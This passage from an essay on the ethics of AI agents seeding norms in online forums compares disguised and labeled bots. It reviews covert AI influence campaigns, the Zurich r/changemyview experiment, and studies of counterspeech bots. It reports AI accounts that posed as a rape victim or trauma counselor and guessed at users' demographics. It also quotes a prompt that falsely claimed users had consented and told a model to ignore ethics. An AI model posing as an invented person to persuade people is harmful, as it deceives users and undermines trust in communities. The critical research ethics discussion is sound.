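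Tim Worstall, a reader of Schliesser's essay, pointed out that some counterfeit coins were made of cheap metal, while others contained the proper gold or silver but came from an unauthorized mint. Marta is a mixture of both. Her advice about sticky shutters is worth as much as anyone's if it's correct, but her example is like the cheap metal coin because no person took the trouble to set it.

Dennett's remedies include heavy penalties, liability for the companies that make these systems, and a watermark like those on banknotes. The watermark is meant to expose fakes, so his argument gives no obvious reason to forbid Forum Helper.

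### Cover for hostile agents

Tolerating kind covert agents may also protect harmful ones. According to The Jerusalem Post, a *New York Times* investigation in September 2026 found that AI agents were running thousands of fake accounts for state-backed Chinese and Iranian groups and for two private Israeli firms. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the *Times* that such agents can "blend in and look more like a human user".

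One of the firms, IntelEye, operated about 1,000 such accounts. The investigation found that the company used them to manipulate discussion of the upcoming Israeli elections, with posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied running influence campaigns. He said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models, and that its agents weren't very successful at boosting engagement.

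Other users had no way to judge that explanation, because an account run for research can post the same comments as one run to sway an election. Moderators can remove any disguised agent they detect if their forum bans them all, but if it allows well-meaning ones, they must also establish who runs each agent and why. Anyone they catch can claim good intentions. A hostile operator could also have an agent behave like Marta for six months, then start posting about politics once members trust it.

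The *Times* investigation is not evidence that tolerance of kind bots helped these campaigns, and banning Marta wouldn't have stopped them, because hostile operators act without permission. A platform could also keep a private register of approved covert agents so that its staff could tell them apart from intruders, though members would still have to trust the staff. So this argument gives moderators a good reason for a general rule against disguise, but it doesn't show that Marta herself wrongs anyone.

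### What a good cause can excuse

The moderators who run Marta can say they meant well and that the forum is now kinder. Bilewicz and colleagues, who ran a disguised bot on Reddit to reduce verbal abuse, also had an aim few people would fault.

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence is no less manipulative when its aim or result is good. They accept that it might be justified when the result is important enough, as in stopping a kidnapping, but insist that the harm to the target's autonomy still has to be weighed. A forum where people forget to say thank you is far from such an extreme case, but one where abuse is driving someone toward suicide is much closer, provided that no open intervention would work in time.

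Under Noggle's Mistake Account, how wrong manipulation is depends partly on how bad the resulting mistake is. A member who believes Marta is real and becomes slightly more polite has made a minor mistake, but one who confides in her about a bereavement has made a much worse one, and good intentions don't make it less bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether this explains why people often experience manipulation as a violation. Someone who learned the truth about Marta might be furious even if believing in her had done them no harm.

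On Klenk's account, people can manipulate someone they want to help if they don't care whether that person sees the reasons. Parents of small children often do this, as do designers who rely on nudges. But Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible, as with young children. The moderators could therefore admit to manipulating people and still defend it. They couldn't use the parents' excuse that children don't yet grasp reasons well. Critics of paternalism object to treating adults as if they, too, grasped reasons poorly.

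Some philosophers would judge the moderators less harshly. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen counts many of the small things people do to put one another at ease as manipulation, and doesn't think it is typically bad. Both are persuasive about ordinary social life, but people who flirt or flatter generally know that others do it too and can respond in kind, whereas Marta's readers don't know there is anything to respond to.

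A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. An interrogator may trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but not if asking openly would work as well. On this view, good results don't excuse moderators who never tried posting the rules or labeling the agent. Others hold that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that the presumption disappears in some settings, such as games and theater. Players in an online role-playing game who know that some of the villagers are programs have accepted a little deception as part of the game, but nobody on the camera forum had accepted Marta in this way.

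## The case for open agents and community consent

Supporters of a third view think a forum can agree to have agents, much as players of a role-playing game accept agents in their game. In their view, moderators may seed a norm if they label the agent, explain its purpose, and let the community refuse it.

This rules out Marta, the retired teacher invented for the camera forum. Forum Helper would be acceptable only if the moderators tagged it "automated" and also posted a notice saying that they run it, that they want people to thank those who help them more often, and that they will remove the account if members don't want it.

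The power to refuse is a separate condition because people can know what someone is doing to them and still be unable to stop it. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt discusses the worry that nudging gives governments power over citizens that is hard to control individually or democratically. Moderators who can add AI accounts whenever they like have a similar power on a smaller scale.

### Could the moderators defend it in public?

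In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt what they call the publicity principle, which they credit to the philosopher John Rawls. It bars a government from choosing a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They argue that a government that breaks this rule faces embarrassment or worse if the policy comes out. Their more important reason is that officials who rely on a policy they couldn't defend openly fail to respect citizens and treat them as things to be managed.

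The same test works for moderators. Those running Forum Helper can explain all of it without much discomfort. Moderators running Marta could easily defend their aim, but to defend the method they would have to post something like "we invented a retired teacher because you would have paid less attention to a program," and most would be uncomfortable doing that.

The test is hypothetical, so moderators who are sure of their own good intentions can always imagine a defense that would persuade everyone. Timing also matters, because members who hear the defense after six months of Marta's posts can complain but can no longer refuse. A stricter version would require moderators to defend the agent to the people who will read its posts, before it starts posting. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that a nudge can satisfy the publicity principle and still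 be unacceptable.

### Announcing the method and marking each post

A government could announce on its website that it hides health messages in television programs, and viewers would still not know which programs contain them. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, calls this "type interference transparency" because people know only that someone is using a type of influence. With "token interference transparency", they can recognize each instance.

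On the camera forum, a pinned notice saying "some accounts here are automated and set an example" tells readers that such accounts exist, while a label on each automated post shows which posts come from them. If the notice also says how many such accounts there are and what they do, a reader can correct her count of the people who give thanks. But she still can't tell whether the thanks she received yesterday came from a person.

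Bovens requires that it be "in principle possible for everyone who is watchful to unmask the manipulation", but he doesn't require anyone to announce each instance. A cafeteria that puts fruit first meets this requirement, since anyone who looks can see the order. A clumsy scripted bot might also meet it, because it repeats itself. A well-written language-model agent probably doesn't, and watchfulness will help less as the models improve. So even under Bovens's fairly lenient rule, a label on each of these agents' posts is almost necessary. He also observes that some nudges work better when people are unaware of them, which tempts moderators to leave the label off.

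Hansen, in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, calls a nudge transparent if the people it affects can work out who is behind it, what they intend and how they are going about it. A label reading "automated" covers only part of how. The moderators could add the rest with a one-line link to their notice.

Respect for members is a better argument for labeling agents than the common claim that nobody can resist an influence they can't see. Members are entitled to know which other members are real people when they judge what the community thinks. De Marco and Douglas reject the claim about resistance in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, and the camera forum gives their view some support. A member who finds thank-you notes silly still won't write them, whether or not he knows about Marta.

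### Who can agree for a community?

Medical researchers ask each patient for consent. If the camera forum's moderators asked each of their 40 posters, and each had a 95% chance of agreeing independently of the others, the chance that all 40 would agree would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. A single objector could block something everyone else wanted. On a forum with millions of members, unanimous consent would be practically impossible.

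If the moderators instead gave each member a button to hide Forum Helper, members who used it would still be subject to the norm the agent seeded, because other people now enforce it. The button would be a good solution if the agent only talked to people one at a time.

Moderators are a sensible authority for an outsider to approach, because they can consent quickly and usually know what their members will tolerate. But members rarely elect their moderators, and moderators can't credibly give permission when the agent is their own idea, as it is on the camera forum.

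Platform owners have the legal right to admit or exclude accounts, and their users have accepted terms of service that hardly anyone reads. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) describes how, in 2010, the political scientist James Fowler asked an ethics review board to waive consent for a Facebook experiment on voter participation. He argued that the risk was minimal, that users had already granted Facebook the right to run such studies, that asking so many people would be extremely costly, and that asking might change how they responded. The board agreed. The last argument is reasonable, since people who know that researchers are studying turnout may vote because of it. The argument about cost is weak, because websites routinely get people to accept cookies with one click. The terms of service show that users let Facebook run a website, but they are little evidence that users had a considered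 view about experiments.

A vote can represent very few people, even though it looks like the fairest method. If 1,000 people regularly read the camera forum, 100 of them post, 40 vote on Forum Helper and 25 vote yes, the agent wins with 62.5% of the vote but the active support of only 2.5% of its audience. People who only read may have no account to vote with, although they too learn from the forum how people treat beginners. Newcomers who join next month will have had no say either. An operator with 300 covert accounts could also win any such vote, so the moderators need to know which accounts belong to humans before they hold one.

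None of these bodies can give adequate consent alone, but a combination might. The owner would permit the agent, the members would vote on it, and everyone would see a notice, newcomers when they sign up and readers at the top of the page. The permission would expire after, say, six months so that newer members could vote too. This much procedure is easier to justify for a bot that rebukes people than for one that thanks them.

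### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-known case in which nobody asked the community for consent took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and anyone whose view changes awards the commenter a "delta".

In April 2024, a University of Zurich researcher submitted four planned studies to a faculty ethics committee, as Swissinfo reported in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the only one involving AI bots "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The university says the lead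 researcher left in September and began the study only afterwards.

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. Ho reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the remaining 13 together posted 10 to 15 times a day. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments.

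The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how these language-model agents worked with some human supervision. For each post, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 16 candidate replies, another model selected one through a knockout tournament, and the account posted it, typically after around 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment. Some replies drew only on the post itself. Others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the community's style. A third group used a profile of the poster, containing a model's guesses about their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics based on their last 100 posts and comments. In the profiling prompt, the researchers falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, and they told the model to "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

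The accounts used invented identities. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

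Such lapses were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% adopted some identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. Human commenters relied on personal experience even more, relative to outside sources, but unlike the AI, they had experiences to draw on.

#### What the draft found

The draft reports that 18% of the personalized comments earned a delta, as did 17% of those based on the post alone and 9% of those in the community's style, compared with a human baseline of 3%. That baseline includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly, so "three to six times" the human rate somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. In a more informative comparison with individual members, personalized comments ranked in the 98th percentile even among experts, meaning members who had already earned many deltas.

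The exact figures warrant caution. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478, and nobody knows whether the missing posters were harder to persuade. The researchers counted 137 deltas for the accounts in total, or roughly one for every 13 comments, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. That is still well above the human rate.

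The profiling seems to have gained the researchers almost nothing, since the difference between 18% and 17% is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. To do it, they guessed at strangers' ethnicity and politics without permission.

The draft also notes that no user suggested in the discussions that AI had written the comments, so the kind of watchful member Bovens had in mind apparently did not detect these agents. Reddit did hide most of the accounts but says it didn't know about the experiment, so it presumably took them for ordinary spam.

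#### What happened when people found out

The researchers wrote to the moderators of r/changemyview on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and apologized, but said the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views.

The researchers' main defense, according to Ho, was that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors." This is a good argument for the experiment's scientific value, but a much weaker one for inventing a rape survivor. People who ask for counterarguments have agreed to hear them, but they haven't agreed to false testimony, which is what a made-up memory is.

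The moderators filed a complaint with the university and told the community on April 26. They wrote that if the researchers had asked, "we would have declined." They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments originally approved to personalized ones without going back to the ethics committee. The moderators added that "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," by which they meant that the harm reaches people who never spoke to one of the accounts. Retraction Watch's article *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quoted Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would now trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

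Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The ethics committee had formally warned the principal investigator, but the university at first opposed suppressing the results, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Within days, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that the committee would coordinate with online communities before future studies. The researchers apologized again and this time did not defend the experiment.

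One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated. He had left most other social media because it was so toxic, and saw r/changemyview as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas." But he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

#### Why a persuasion experiment matters here

This was a test of persuasion, not norm seeding. A delta records that one person changed their mind about a topic such as teachers' pay. The researchers didn't measure whether members began to argue differently or formed new beliefs about how other members behave, so the 18% figure gives no evidence about whether Marta would make a forum more polite.

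The consent question is the same, though, because in both cases somebody places disguised agents in a human community to change the people in it, and those people can't refuse something they don't know about. If anything, the moderators' point about communities applies more strongly to norm seeding, because its whole purpose is to change the community.

The case also shows that the lax form of the publicity test achieves little. The researchers always planned to disclose the experiment, and they did later defend it to the people affected, although anonymously, for fear of reprisals. An operator can thus be willing to defend an influence in public and still conceal it until it is too late to do anything about it. The stricter form would have stopped the researchers in November, because the moderators would have refused.

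### What users say they want

Straub, Burton and colleagues surveyed 499 American social media users for *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (2024), published the month before the Zurich experiment began. They described four real experiments and asked how acceptable each one was. On average, respondents found them somewhat acceptable. Liberals were more accepting than conservatives, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

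Straub and colleagues then asked people which features of an experiment mattered most to them. Participants' awareness of the study ranked first of nine features, with 38.3% of respondents rating it extremely important. Only 11.2% said the same about how long researchers gathered data, which ranked last, while 21.2% said it about what kind of data they gathered. Respondents cared less about whether the experiment changed anyone's behavior, or whether a researcher or an automated account delivered the treatment.

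That last finding suggests that people object less to bots as such than to not being asked, or at least told, about them. But the survey is limited evidence for this. Most respondents didn't give awareness the top rating, and reading a short description of an experiment on strangers is very different from discovering that the abuse survivor who confided in you was a program.

### Too much consent, or too little

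Defenders of guidance have a serious objection to requiring community consent. Hostile operators won't ask for it, so the requirement binds only people with scruples. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users without disclosing them, while independent researchers struggle to run any. If every community can refuse, the public may learn about covert agents only from those who profit from them.

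Consent is less of an obstacle than the Zurich researchers claimed. The r/changemyview moderators keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in and say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) condemned the Zurich experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* and listed alternatives, including community-led experiments. Other researchers have run a chatbot trial on Reddit with moderators' agreement.

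People can also consent to a type of deception without knowing each instance of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments in which everyone gave informed consent and then talked to a human or an AI without being told which. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's story, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, similarly proposed asking r/changemyview members in general terms whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The reader suspected they would refuse, in which case the researchers would have known that they lacked consent.

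This doesn't fully answer the argument about realism, since people who have agreed to a study are more guarded than ordinary forum members. Researchers probably can't learn some things without deceiving people who haven't consented, a limit that researchers in other fields accept.

A harder case for the consent view is a forum where most members are bullies. They would vote down an agent that objects to bullying, so consent would be missing where the agent could do the most good. The best reply is probably that nobody needs the bullies' permission to enforce a rule against bullying. The platform can ban them openly, but it can't claim that the community agreed to be reformed by the agent's example.

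Critics of manipulation, by contrast, argue that operators should have to do more than label their agents and win a vote. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, contrasts the Zurich accounts with a labeled Meta AI that still claimed to have a child. Jaidka and Ahmed also doubt that disclosure alone is enough, and want auditors to examine how AI agents make themselves credible. A labeled Forum Helper could still be there to benefit advertisers. Stating the agent's purpose is meant to prevent this, but members cannot check whether the statement is true.

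An agent's purpose or method can also change after people have agreed to it. The Zurich researchers altered their method after the ethics review, and a company can swap the model behind an agent overnight. So consent should lapse whenever the operator changes what the agent is for or how it works. I don't expect many operators to volunteer for that, which is a reason for outside audits and for some of the legal labeling requirements.

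### Where the three views part

Part of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle how much a white lie matters on a camera forum. The rest is about facts, such as whether people take up norms from artificial members at all. If they don't, the defenders of guidance can't point to a benefit that justifies the deception, and Forum Helper, though labeled, only adds clutter.

If seeding works as well with a labeled agent as with a disguised one, nobody has a good reason to build Marta, and the guidance and consent views recommend the same thing. If it works only when the agent is disguised, open seeding would be honest but useless, and moderators would have to argue that a kinder forum justifies deceiving its members.

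Defenders and critics of guidance also disagree about how artificial members affect a community over the years. Defenders expect people to pick up good habits and keep them, while critics expect members to stop trusting one another once they learn that some of the friendly members were fake, as Gilbert feared for r/changemyview.

A weakness of the consent view is that it needs enforceable rules. r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI, but its members didn't notice the AI accounts there for four months. If honest operators label their agents and dishonest ones don't, readers may assume that any account without a label is human, which would make an unlabeled agent like Marta more convincing.

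## What happens when a bot objects to bad behavior

A sanctioning reply is the easiest kind of norm seeding to test, because a program can find an insult, object to it within minutes, and then count how often the same person insults people afterwards. Researchers tested such replies in four main field studies between 2015 and 2024. In three of them, they disguised the bot as a person, and some offenders behaved a little better. In the other, an openly artificial chatbot made no measurable difference. The studies don't support the conclusion that the disguise explains these different results.

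### Rebukes from invented people

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) studied white men who had aimed an anti-Black slur at another Twitter user in August or September 2015. He checked each profile by hand and excluded apparent minors, people who seemed to be joking with friends, and anyone who wasn't regularly offensive. Of the remaining 242 men, 51 received no message. The others got a tweet within a day from an account Munger controlled, reminding them that harassment hurts real people. Munger calls these accounts bots, but they were barely automated by today's standards, since he vetted the targets himself and every account sent the same sentence.

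Only the apparent sender varied. Each account had a cartoon portrait of a man with light or dark skin, a name to match, and either no more than 10 followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought. Three of the men who were sent the messages accused the accounts of being bots.

Only the accounts that looked white and had many followers made a statistically significant difference. In the following week, the 50 men they rebuked reduced their use of the slur by 0.26 uses a day more than the control group did, or about two uses over the week. Over a month the difference shrank to 0.11 a day. Munger estimates that the 50 men used the slur 186 fewer times in that month, or under four times each. At two months he found no significant effect. Slur use also fell slightly after rebukes from the other accounts, but chance could explain that. With 44 to 50 men in each group, Munger could easily have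 missed a modest effect.

Some rebukes may have backfired. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, no type of account reduced use of the slur, and those rebuked by a Black-looking account with few followers used it about 0.28 more times a day. The group is so small that this increase may be due to chance. Still, roughly 30% of the rebuked men replied, some with more abuse, so an objection can provoke people.

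New York University's ethics board approved the experiment. Munger didn't ask for consent, on the grounds that a stranger's rebuke is a normal part of using Twitter. He didn't tell the men about the experiment afterwards either, because he would have had to identify himself to people with a record of harassment. The worry is understandable, but a university office could perhaps have written to them on his behalf.

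In October 2016, shortly before the US presidential election, Munger tried the method on partisans in uncivil political arguments. *Don't @ Me* (Munger, 2020) reports that moral appeals reduced incivility more than messages with no moral content, though only over the first week and not on the first day. This suggests that the content of a rebuke matters, and that offenders aren't just reacting to a stranger's attention. The kind of moral appeal did not make the difference he expected for either Republicans or Democrats. Munger states in a corrected footnote that the same university's board had approved this study too.

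Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) automated much more of the work in *Artificial intelligence against hate*. For about six months, their bot monitored two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, and answered personal attacks with sentences it assembled from prewritten parts. Some replies expressed disapproval, such as one suggesting that "using kinder words might be a way to go." Others appealed to general standards like respect, or reminded the attacker that the other person had feelings.

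The researchers wanted the bot to pass as a man, because men make up most of r/MensRights. They bought an account with a posting history, used a male username, and delayed each reply by three to six minutes. One of them also posted from the account every day, discussing the habits of octopuses and recommending jazz albums.

Bilewicz and colleagues measured what share of each user's comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and the 60 days after the bot replied. Among the 454 users who received a reply, the share fell from 2.3% to 1.7% after disapproval, from 2.1% to 1.4% after appeals to norms, and from 2.5% to 2.0% after appeals to empathy. Among 437 control users, it went from 1.9% to 2.0%. The three kinds of reply didn't differ significantly in their effects. For someone who writes 200 comments in two months, a fall from 2.3% to 1.7% means about one fewer attack.

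There are several reasons to doubt that the bot caused all of this. The control users came from other subreddits, so anything that calmed the two chosen communities would look like the bot's doing. The bot also stepped in right after an attack, whereas the researchers split each control user's record at a random moment. The attack that set off the reply presumably counted in the "before" figure. For a user with 60 comments, that one attack is 1.7% of the total, which is more than the whole reported effect. (Control users also had to have at least one attack in their "before" period, which offsets some of this.)

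Another problem is that the researchers kept only users who commented at least as often after the bot's rebuke as before it. This excludes anyone who left in anger or stopped commenting out of embarrassment, two of the most likely reactions to a public rebuke.

Four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, the company whose software both triggered the bot and measured the outcome. The company reports that over 93% of the comments its software flagged in these communities were attacks, but an independent measure would have been more convincing. The article mentions no ethics review, consent or debriefing.

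### A larger trial with weaker results

In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) fixed the biggest flaw in that design by assigning users at random. The paper came out in June 2026, but the trial ran from November 2019 to April 2020, so it is evidence about scripted bots, not today's agents. The team's software found 26,298 Reddit users who had insulted someone, and 2,955 of them were assigned to get a single reply.

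The team wrote 35 replies using seven approaches, and the bot picked one at random each time. Appreciative replies included "I love this sub when we stay friendly," and confrontational ones included "Just stop with the insults already." Others apologized on someone's behalf, proposed a compromise, soothed, withdrew from the argument or posted a joke image. In tests, 12% of the comments that the team's main classifier flagged weren't insults, so the bot probably rebuked some people who hadn't insulted anyone.

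As in the earlier studies, the accounts passed as people. Team members posted from them more often than the bot did, for instance to compare iPads. They kept the bot out of communities about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights, because a pilot suggested it wouldn't be welcome there. That rule would have excluded r/MensRights, where Bilewicz and colleagues did much of their work.

Users who got a reply were just as likely as the control group to insult someone in the following week. Because the trial was randomized, the simple averages are the natural place to look first. Control users posted an average of 1.14 insults that week, and all seven treated groups averaged more, at about 1.22 across the groups. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, and the gap may be due to chance.

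Hemphill and colleagues' evidence for a benefit comes from a statistical model of the people who did insult someone again. It takes account of how insulting each person had been in the previous month. Let *p* be the percentage of a person's comments that month that were insults. According to the model, a bot's reply multiplied the number of insults to expect from that person by

1.064 × 0.987^*p*

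The estimate for someone with *p* = 1 is 5% more insults than for a similar person who got no reply. For someone with *p* = 20, it is 18% fewer. The estimated effect is zero when *p* is just under 5. So the replies may have restrained the worst offenders while slightly provoking everyone else.

Even among the worst offenders, insults didn't fall as a share of all comments. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these users may have become less active but no nicer. That might be enough for their targets, but it isn't evidence that anyone had accepted a norm.

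Appreciation was the only approach that reduced both the number and the share of insults, but its effect also depended on who received it. By the same kind of calculation, an appreciative reply cut insults by more than half for someone with *p* = 20 and raised them by about 25% for someone with *p* = 1. Only 269 people received an appreciative reply, and the team says it wasn't trying to test individual approaches formally.

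Apologizing for someone else's behavior went badly, and Hemphill and colleagues advise moderators against both apologies and compromises. Their text and tables don't always agree. They write that soothing replies had no significant effect on the number of insults, but the table shows about a third more insults.

Other Reddit users gave the most votes to joke images and to replies in which the bot withdrew from the argument, and the fewest to apologies. Popularity was a poor guide to how well a reply worked, since frequent insulters posted more insults after getting a joke image.

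The paper mentions no ethics review, consent or debriefing. The team ran its pilot by hand to make sure the replies caused no obvious harm and avoided communities that explicitly banned bots, but it doesn't report asking any moderators for permission. In that respect the trial resembles the later Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, though its scripts were far milder. The closest any reply came to inventing a personal history was one that began "I know what it's like to have someone get under your skin."

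### Talking it over in private

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used language models and told people they were doing so. They approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven communities agreed to take part. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

Between August 2023 and April 2024, their bot wrote to 7,393 users. Each had posted a comment that a widely used detector rated as toxic and that the community had removed. The bot introduced itself as a bot designed by researchers and asked whether they would like to talk, and 893 agreed without being paid. The researchers randomly assigned 340 to a control group that had no conversation. The other 553 had a private chat with a bot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

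In the first wave, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked why the person had written it. Many people defended themselves, and some found the bot condescending. In the second wave, the bot was more casual and asked about online behavior in general. The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own conduct rose from 12% to 34%. One person attributed their rudeness to their upbringing: "if you're not pushing back, you're losing." But only 9% of people accepted the gentler invitation to talk, compared with 20% in the first wave.

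None of this carried over into a measurable change in behavior. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, people who had chatted with the bot did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted, or whether the community removed another of their comments. In the second wave, roughly 60% of the control group had another comment removed. The estimated effect of a conversation on that figure was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 percentage points lower to 8.5 higher, so a modest benefit is still possible.

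One version of the bot tried to teach a norm directly. It had the community's rules, and its instructions suggested pointing out that most members never post anything toxic. The 101 people assigned to it did no better than the rest. Participants often resisted talk of norms, and Foote and colleagues suspect such reminders sound worse from a bot than from a person.

They also found that people with a more toxic record were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the bot may have had its best conversations with people who had little to improve. Others already knew they were being toxic, and a few said they enjoyed it. A patient conversation might help someone who has never seen his behavior as a problem, but it seems less likely to help someone who knows and doesn't care.

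### Why this doesn't show that disguise works

| Study | How the bot objected | Who it was compared with | Result among offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | One fixed tweet from an invented man | Offenders who heard nothing | Fewer slurs for up to a month, from one type of account in four |
| Bilewicz and colleagues | Public replies built from prewritten parts, from an invented man | Users of other subreddits who heard nothing | Smaller share of attacks over 60 days |
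| Hemphill and colleagues | One prewritten public reply from an account posing as a person | Randomly chosen offenders who heard nothing | No overall improvement in a week; fewer insults from frequent insulters |
| Foote and colleagues | Private chat with an openly artificial language model | Volunteers who had no chat | No significant change in four weeks |

Disguise is less closely linked to success than it first appears, and at most it helps in some circumstances. Hemphill and colleagues ran by far the largest disguised trial and found no overall improvement. All four of Munger's account types were disguised, but three had no detectable effect.

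Foote and colleagues' study also differs from the others in ways besides openness. Its private chats, unlike public replies, gave offenders no sign that other people might be watching. Munger's subjects were rebuked whether they wanted it or not, but 88% of the people Foote and colleagues invited never took part, and those people may well have been the most defiant.

The control groups differ even more. In the disguised studies, the controls heard nothing from the researchers. Foote and colleagues' controls had all had a comment removed and received a message from a bot. In the first wave, they learned from that message that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic. They had received an open objection from a bot before the comparison began, so the study measures only what a conversation added to it. An open sanctioning reply might work quite well, but this design could not detect that.

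The researchers also measured different outcomes. Munger would count a man who replaced a racial slur with an ordinary insult as a success, but Foote and colleagues' detector would probably still rate him as toxic.

The best evidence for disguise is Munger's finding about race and followers. If men listen only to someone who seems to be like them and to have some standing, a labeled bot starts at a disadvantage. But it might get its standing elsewhere, for example by posting on the moderators' behalf. Munger and Bilewicz and colleagues disguised their bots because they assumed that people would react differently to a known one. That assumption is sensible, but neither study tested it, which would require sending the same reply with and without a label. Even if disguise did help, critics who define manipulation as hidden influence would still object to it.

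These results also don't establish what a modern agent could do in public. Hemphill and colleagues think they underestimated bots because they chose replies at random, without regard to the insult or the community. A language model can fit its reply to both. But *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of which replies to abuse work best under which conditions.

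### One offender or a whole community

Suppose two of the camera forum's 40 posters write nearly all its insults, and a bot gets both of them to stop. The insults almost disappear, but the other 38 may not have changed their beliefs about what members do and approve of. If another rude member turns up, the forum still depends on the bot. Alternatively, the two offenders might carry on, while people who read the bot's objections conclude that insults are unwelcome and some of them start objecting too. Counting only the two offenders' insults would then make the bot look like a failure, even though it had strengthened a norm.

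All four studies mainly tracked offenders, so they are mostly evidence about deterrence. Apart from the offender, only people who clicked on the offending tweet could see Munger's rebuke. He had planned to test whether the effect spread through the men's networks, but the analysis was not technically feasible. Foote and colleagues' conversations had no audience.

An offender who behaves better after a bot objects may not have accepted a norm. He may have felt watched, or taken the reply as a warning that a ban was coming. Munger did not ask the men in his study what they thought other Twitter users approved of, so his explanation that they had revised their beliefs about norms is a guess. It is a reasonable guess because the sender's identity seemed to matter, but a man might also be warier of offending someone with 500 followers.

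Bilewicz and colleagues came closest to studying a whole community. In a supplementary analysis, they compared the decline in attacks on r/MensRights with the trend in similar subreddits where the bot hadn't posted, and they report that the comparison supports their main result. But a subreddit's total would fall even if only the users the bot rebuked made fewer attacks. Attacks in a single subreddit can also decline for many other reasons, such as a change of moderators.

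In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the onlookers instead. They recruited 52 people in China aged 18 to 27 who were active online and opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent about it. Each participant read eight hateful posts on an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and then a reply to each from Civilbot, an account tagged as belonging to the platform. GPT-5 had written the replies.

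Participants generally found Civilbot credible and took its replies as a sign that the community rejects hate speech, though many thought its reasoning was shallow. Some felt encouraged to speak up themselves, while others were content to let the bot object for them, which is what critics of automated guidance fear. When its replies were poor, some participants were discouraged and others wanted to step in and do better.

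So a labeled bot can apparently convey disapproval to people reading along. The evidence is thin, because these participants already opposed hate speech and answered right after reading each reply, on a site they would never use again. A better test would randomly choose which communities get bots. Researchers would ask members who had never received a reply what they thought other members approved of, observe how they behaved, and check both again after removing the bots. The rule-posting experiment on the science forum came closer to this than any of the four bot studies, since it measured the behavior of newcomers in general, not only people who had already broken a rule.

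## Whether people follow the good example of an artificial member

Forum Helper, the labeled agent on the camera forum, can set an example without ever rebuking anyone, by thanking people and answering beginners patiently where other members can see. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of example in games and short chats rather than in working communities. In these experiments, people readily copied players the researchers had planted when copying earned them money, but did so much less when it left them worse off.

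### A quarter of the group

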